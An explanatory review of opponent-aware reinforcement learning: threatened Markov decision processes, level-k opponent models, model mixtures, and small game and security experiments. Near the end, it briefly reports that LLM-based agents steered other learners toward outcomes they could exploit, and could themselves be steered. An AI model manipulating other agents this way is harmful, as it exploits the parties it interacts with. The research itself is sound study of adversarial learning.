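A mail provider usually has to change its filter repeatedly as spammers change their messages. Each round gives each side evidence about the other. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) extended ARA to such sequences of decisions. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) added further methods and tests, and its 2026 revision compared the paper's method with several recent competing methods.

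### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which actions lead to high reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability that action a in state s leads to each next state s', and the reward r that follows. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The learner tries to maximize its total reward, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ for every round of delay. If γ is 0.8, a reward of 10 that arrives in three rounds is worth 5.12 now.

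Q-learning is a simple way to learn good behaviour in an MDP. The learner keeps a table Q(s, a) with her estimate of the total reward she will get if she takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each move she updates one entry:

Q(s, a) := (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a')),

where the learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Suppose an entry is 4, the learner receives 10, and the best entry in the next state is 5. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, the new entry is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (10 + 4) = 5. She usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε she moves at random, so that she keeps learning about the others.

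A Q-learner's estimates converge if the environment stays the same. An opponent who adapts violates this condition, because the same action in the same state can give a high reward one week and a low one the next. Her Q-function does not include the opponent's actions, so she averages over his old and new behaviour as if the difference were random. If he notices which action she prefers, he can also respond in a way that lowers its reward.

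### Adding the opponent to the model

A threatened Markov decision process (TMDP) extends an MDP with a set of opponent actions b and the learner's beliefs p_A(b|s) about how likely the opponent is to take each action in state s. Rewards and next states depend on both the learner's and the opponent's actions. Rios Insua and colleagues describe the TMDP as an extension of their simultaneous-move model to many stages.

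The learner's table now has an entry for every pair of actions, and she updates it with

Q(s, a, b) := (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α (r + γ max_{a'} Σ_{b'} p_A(b'|s') Q(s', a', b')).

To choose an action, she averages the entries over what she expects him to do:

Q(s, a) = Σ_b p_A(b|s) Q(s, a, b).

In an example with one state, action A gives the learner a reward of 10 if the opponent makes a friendly move and −5 if he makes a hostile one, while action B always gives 2. In this model her choice does not affect what he does next, so expected future rewards are the same for both actions and she can compare the immediate rewards. If she thinks his two moves are equally likely, A has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and she chooses it. A minimax learner chooses B, because A can give −5.

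The update rule takes the maximum outside the average because the learner has to move without seeing the opponent's move. If she could see it first, she would play A against a friendly move and B against a hostile one, for an average of 6.

Separate entries for each of the opponent's actions let the learner respond faster when he changes his behaviour. She only has to relearn how likely a hostile move is, not the reward for playing A against it. She also gains evidence about his behaviour whichever action she takes. A plain Q-learner who has switched to B learns nothing more about A until a random move makes her try it, which happens about once in 20 rounds if 10% of her moves are random.

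This advantage depends on the defender seeing her opponent's action after every round, and some versions of the method also require her to see his reward. Gallego and colleagues argue that intrusion logs and forensic reports usually reveal what attackers did and what damage they caused. But the damage to the defender is not the same as the attacker's profit. In most of their security tests, they assumed that the attacker's reward was the negative of the defender's.

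### What the convergence proof covers

Gallego and colleagues prove that the new update rule converges. If the entries of two tables differ by at most D, then after the full update, which averages over rewards and next states, they differ by at most γD, because averages and maxima never increase the largest difference and discounting multiplies it by γ. With γ = 0.8, a difference of 100 falls below 1 after 21 updates. The update therefore leaves only one table unchanged, and the standard proof for Q-learning shows that the learner's estimates approach it, provided she keeps trying every combination of state and actions while the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

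The proof assumes that the opponent's probabilities p(b|s) never change and that the learner knows them or has a good estimate. The first assumption, which Gallego and colleagues acknowledge, is a severe limit because an opponent with fixed probabilities is just part of the environment. Averaging over the opponent's moves gives an ordinary MDP, in which plain Q-learning also converges. A second lemma in the 2018 paper concerns the values averaged over these moves, and its update is exactly the ordinary Q-learning update for the averaged environment. The theorem does not guarantee convergence against an opponent who learns, so the case for using the method there depends on experiments.

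### Counting past moves

The simplest way to form the beliefs p_A is to count the opponent's moves. The learner starts with a Dirichlet prior, which works like a few imaginary observations of each move, and adds one to a move's count each time she sees it. Her probability for a move is its count divided by the total. Gallego and colleagues call this FPQ-learning, after fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which players respond to the frequencies of each other's past moves.

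In the example, a learner with a Dirichlet(1, 1) prior begins with one imaginary move of each kind. After three hostile moves, her probability for a friendly move is 1/5. Action A is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so she plays B. She would have switched after the first hostile move, which lowers the probability to 1/3 and the value of A to 0. She prefers A only while the probability is above 7/15, or about 0.47. After the three hostile moves, three friendly moves in a row would bring it back to 0.5.

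Counts react slowly once they are large, and an opponent can exploit this. Suppose he plays friendly for 100 rounds and then turns hostile for good. The learner will play A for another 115 rounds before her estimate falls below the threshold. Gallego and colleagues therefore multiply all the counts by a factor λ before they add each new move. With λ = 0.8, the learner in effect remembers about five moves, and she gives up A after four hostile ones. The price is a noisier forecast when the opponent's habits are stable. (Their printed algorithm adds the new move to the counts from before the multiplication, which would cancel it, but the text makes the intention clear.)

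With many states, the learner would need separate counts of the opponent's actions for each one. Gallego and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule, p(b|s) ∝ p(s|b) p(b), where b is the opponent's action and s is the state. They suggest keeping a compact counter for each action that records approximately how often he took it in each state. If he remembers the previous round, they approximate his behaviour by a weighted average of three simpler forecasts, one based on the learner's last action, one on his own last action and one on the current state. The number of parameters then grows linearly with the length of his memory instead of exponentially.

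### Reasoning one level above the opponent

A learner that only counts its opponent's moves ignores the possibility that the opponent is predicting the learner. Level-k reasoning, an idea from experimental economics, models this in steps. A level-0 player ignores its opponent. A level-1 player assumes its opponent is level-0 and counts the opponent's moves. In general, a level-k player assumes that its opponent reasons at level k − 1.

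After each round, a level-2 learner updates a second table of the values she thinks the opponent assigns to his own actions, calculating them as he would if he were counting her moves. From this table she works out which action he now prefers, leaves some probability for random moves, and uses the resulting probabilities as p_A to update her own table. The computation per round grows in proportion to the level. In one set of timings by Gallego and colleagues, plain Q-learning took 11 seconds and a level-3 learner took 35.

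In the example, suppose a hostile move gives the opponent a payoff of 3 if the learner plays A and −1 if she plays B, while a friendly move gives him 0. If he counts her moves, he is hostile whenever A makes up more than a quarter of them. A level-2 learner keeps the same count and plays A only when A's share is a quarter or less. She therefore plays A every fourth round, always faces a friendly move, and earns an average of (10 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 4.

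Her rule does not change if he reasons differently from what she assumes, but her earnings do:

| The opponent | What he does | Her average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, as she assumes | Hostile when A's share of her moves is above 1/4 | 4 |
| Level 2 | Expects her to count his moves, so he is hostile when his own friendly share is above 7/15 | 2 |
| Level 3 | Expects the rule she really uses, so he is hostile exactly when she plays A | 0.25 |

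Against an opponent one level higher than assumed, she loses her advantage and earns the same as if she had always played B. She thinks he is watching her count, but he is managing his own count, so his hostile moves are unrelated to her timing. An opponent two levels higher than assumed predicts her perfectly, and she would have done much better with the safe action.

The level-2 learner can also overestimate how much her opponent reasons. If he is level-0 and always friendly, she still plays A only every fourth round and earns 4, when she could have earned 10.

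### Several models at once

A learner who doesn't know the opponent's level can keep several models of him and give each a probability. In the scheme of Gallego and colleagues, each model predicts his next move and gains one point if the prediction is correct. A model's probability is its share of the total points.

They call this a Bayesian update, but it differs from Bayes' rule applied to the models. Suppose one model predicts 90% of the opponent's moves and another predicts 50%. Their weights settle near 64% and 36%, however long the game lasts. Bayes' rule would multiply each weight by the probability that the model had given to the observed move, and nearly all the weight would soon go to the better model. The point system leaves more weight on weaker models, which may help if the opponent changes his method.

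When no model predicts the opponent's move, Gallego and colleagues leave every model's points unchanged, so a learner cannot tell from the weights that all her models are wrong. In the table above, the level-3 opponent contradicts the level-1 model in every round. The learner would notice this only if her set included a model that predicted better, or if she separately recorded how often all her models failed.

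### Games with two actions

Gallego and colleagues began with three classic games in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They repeated each game 20,000 times against a plain Q-learner and ran ten simulations of each pairing.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 3. Two plain Q-learners never settled on a stable pattern. The counting learner settled on defection and led its opponent to defect too. Gallego and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that it earned less than a plain Q-learner did in the same position.

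They attribute this to the specification of the game. In the update rule, defecting gives the learner a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever she believes about the opponent's next move. Cooperation is worthwhile only if it changes what he does later, and her beliefs cannot represent this effect without memory of the previous round. When the state included that round, she learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent, who copied her last move; when it did not, both players defected.

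In the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is best for both players, the counting learner soon reached mutual cooperation, while two plain Q-learners wavered between cooperating and defecting. In Chicken, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 and the cooperator loses 2, but if both defect, each loses 4. The results in Chicken depended heavily on the opponent. WoLF-PHC, an algorithm from 2001, learns slowly while it is winning and fast while it is losing. LOQA, from 2024, assumes that the other player is a Q-learner and chooses its own moves partly for their effect on what that player learns.

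| Learner | Opponent | Where play settled | Her reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Plain Q-learner | He gives way | 1 |
| Level 1 | WoLF-PHC | She gives way | −2 |
| Level 2 | WoLF-PHC | He gives way | 1 |
| Level 1 | LOQA | She gives way | −2 |
| Level 2 | LOQA | Both defect | −4 |
| Several models | LOQA | She gives way | −2 |

The level-2 learner predicted that LOQA would give way, but it never did, and she did worse than a learner who only counted its past actions. The mixture identified LOQA as committed to defection and took the smaller loss. Gallego and colleagues conclude that no fixed level is best and that the practical benefit comes from choosing among models as evidence arrives.

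They also compared the mixture with MBOM, a 2022 method that models opponents at several levels of reasoning and mixes them in a similar way. The game was Matching Pennies, in which the learner wins 1 if the two choices match and loses 1 if they differ, so the equilibrium value is 0. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, both methods earned 0.45 per round. Against a naive learner, the mixture earned 0.42 and MBOM 0.37. Against an opponent that reasoned about the learner, the mixture earned 0.86 and MBOM 0.14.

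Those differences are large, but they come from very small games. Gallego and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and they replaced LOQA's sampled estimates with exact calculations, which are possible only when a game has a handful of outcomes.

### Two boxes, three posts and a grid

The security tests start with the friend or foe environment, which Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017 as part of a set of safety tests for reinforcement learning. The learner picks one of two boxes, and an opponent decides which box gives a reward of 50 and which gives a reward of −50. The opponent keeps a running estimate of how often the learner picks each box, with more weight on recent rounds, and puts the positive reward in the box with the lower estimate.

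Without the room to walk through, the game has one state and two actions. Over 5,000 rounds, a plain Q-learner ended up with about −20 per round, a level-1 learner with a short memory with 0, and a level-2 learner with about 40. Tossing a coin would average 0, so the plain Q-learner did worse than chance and the level-1 learner only matched it. The level-2 result is close to the limit of 45, which a learner would average if it predicted the opponent perfectly but still made 10% of its own moves at random.

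The level-2 learner managed this although the opponent was not a level-1 Q-learner. Gallego and colleagues take this as evidence that the method tolerates a wrong model of the opponent, but the evidence is limited because this opponent is very predictable. Anyone who alternates between the boxes will find the prize every time after the first round. Gallego and colleagues also changed the rewards that the learner attributes to the opponent, from ±50 to ±1 and to 1 or 0, and got similar results. All three versions rank the opponent's outcomes in the same order, so the test gives little evidence about how the method would handle an opponent with other aims.

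Against stronger opponents, the results followed the pattern of the worked example. When a level-2 learner faced a level-2 opponent, both chose each box half the time, and she earned 0. A level-3 learner beat a level-2 opponent. The game is zero-sum, so a level-2 learner would also lose to a level-3 opponent, who is two levels above the one she assumes. The level-3 learner failed to exploit a level-1 opponent because she overestimated his level. When she kept models of both level-1 and level-2 opponents, she put most of the probability on the correct one and could exploit him.

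With the room restored, the learner had to walk to a box and received a reward of −1 for every step. The level-2 learner again earned positive rewards, and the plain Q-learner lost even more than before. The level-2 learner's results hardly depended on the learning rates but did depend on how often it moved randomly at the start. Its average reward was about 48 when 1% of its first moves were random, 43 with 10%, and 15 with 50%.

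In a further test, a defender placed two guards across three posts against two attackers. She gained 1 for each attacked post where her guards outnumbered the attackers and lost 1 for each where they were outnumbered. The counting learner lost less than the plain Q-learner. Gallego and colleagues used this test to illustrate a shortcut for several opponents, in which the learner forecasts each one separately and multiplies the probabilities. But both attackers followed the same rule and always chose the same post as each other. If each attacker chooses each post a third of the time, the shortcut gives a one-third chance that they choose the same post, when the true chance is 1.

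The largest test was a game on a five-by-five grid, in which two players race for two coins over 12 steps. A table would need more than 1.5 million entries, so Gallego and colleagues used a linear formula with 400 parameters for the Q-learner and a somewhat larger one for the level-2 learner. The level-2 learner earned more than its opponent, a plain Q-learner. Replacing the linear formula with a neural network made no significant difference.

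### Worst-case and equilibrium versions of Q-learning

Other researchers had adapted Q-learning to opponents long before. Their methods also store a value for each pair of actions, and they differ mainly in how they value the next state. Minimax-Q, which Michael Littman proposed in 1994, assumes that the opponent will make the move worst for the learner, and lets her randomise to protect herself. Nash-Q (2003) estimates both players' tables and assumes that they will play an equilibrium. Friend-or-foe-Q (2001) requires the learner to know in advance whether the other player is on her side, and assumes that he will make the move most helpful to her if he is, or most harmful if he isn't.

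In the one-state example, with the opponent's payoffs as above, the methods value the state as follows, leaving out the future.

| Method | How it values a state | Value | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMDP, even beliefs | max_a Σ_b p_A(b\|s) Q(s, a, b) | 2.5 | A |
| Minimax-Q, or friend-or-foe-Q with a foe | max_π min_b Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a, b), where π(a) is her probability of playing a | 2 | B |
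| Friend-or-foe-Q with a friend | max_{a,b} Q(s, a, b) | 10 | A |
| Nash-Q | Her expected reward in an equilibrium of both players' tables | 2 | A a quarter of the time |

Gallego and colleagues did not test these methods because, they explain, the methods need common knowledge of the payoffs, a zero-sum game, or advance knowledge of whether the other player is a friend. This reason is unconvincing for minimax-Q, which needs only the learner's own rewards and the opponent's observed moves. The level-2 learner in the friend-or-foe test also assumed a zero-sum game. In that test, a minimax-Q learner would choose each box half the time and average 0 against every opponent. That is a more demanding baseline than a plain Q-learner at −20, and the level-1 learner would not have beaten it.

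Nash-Q has to learn the opponent's values from his rewards, but so does a level-2 learner unless she guesses them, so Nash-Q's disadvantage is smaller than the reference to common knowledge suggests. Nash-Q also assumes that the opponent plays an equilibrium, which lowers the learner's earnings when he doesn't. Against the counting opponent in the example, an equilibrium player earns 2 per round and the level-2 learner earns 4.

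### Influencing what the opponent learns

TMDP learners forecast the opponent's behaviour and respond to it. Their update rule does not account for how a current move may change his later behaviour, unless the state records enough history to capture this effect. Opponent-shaping methods use that influence deliberately. The best known is LOLA (2018), in which a learner calculates how her strategy will alter the opponent's next learning step and chooses her strategy accordingly.

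LOLA needs the parameters of the opponent's strategy, or an estimate of them, so Gallego and colleagues did not test it. It also takes a lot of computation. *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, a LessWrong essay, attributes this to LOLA's high-order derivatives and presents Advantage Alignment as a new and more accessible method. LOQA is another successor, and it requires no more information than a TMDP learner has. Gallego and colleagues ran POLA, a 2022 successor, with an estimate of the learner's strategy, and it gave the same pattern of results as LOQA.

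Shaping now works with much larger models, though still in small games. Segura et al. (2026), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, report that agents built on large language models steered other learners towards outcomes the agents could exploit in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies and Chicken, and improved coordination in the Stag Hunt. They also found that such agents can be steered too. A learner who updates her beliefs from an opponent's moves can be steered in the same way, as the level-1 learner's concession to LOQA shows.

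Research on larger environments has mostly moved away from explicit levels of reasoning. *Opponent modeling based on subgoal inference* (2024) infers an opponent's intermediate goals, because different strategies often share them. It reports better adaptation than earlier methods in a variety of tasks, including against unfamiliar opponents. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that decide in advance which information represents an opponent's intent, such as his next action or a future state. The TMDP does this, since p_A(b|s) describes only his next action.

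Gallego and colleagues have tested learners up to level 3 and leave higher levels and continuous actions, such as steering an aircraft, to future work. They advise a learner who does not know her opponent to start at a low level, try the next one up for a while, and keep it only if the rewards improve. An opponent who recognises the trial could let it succeed and then exploit the learner.
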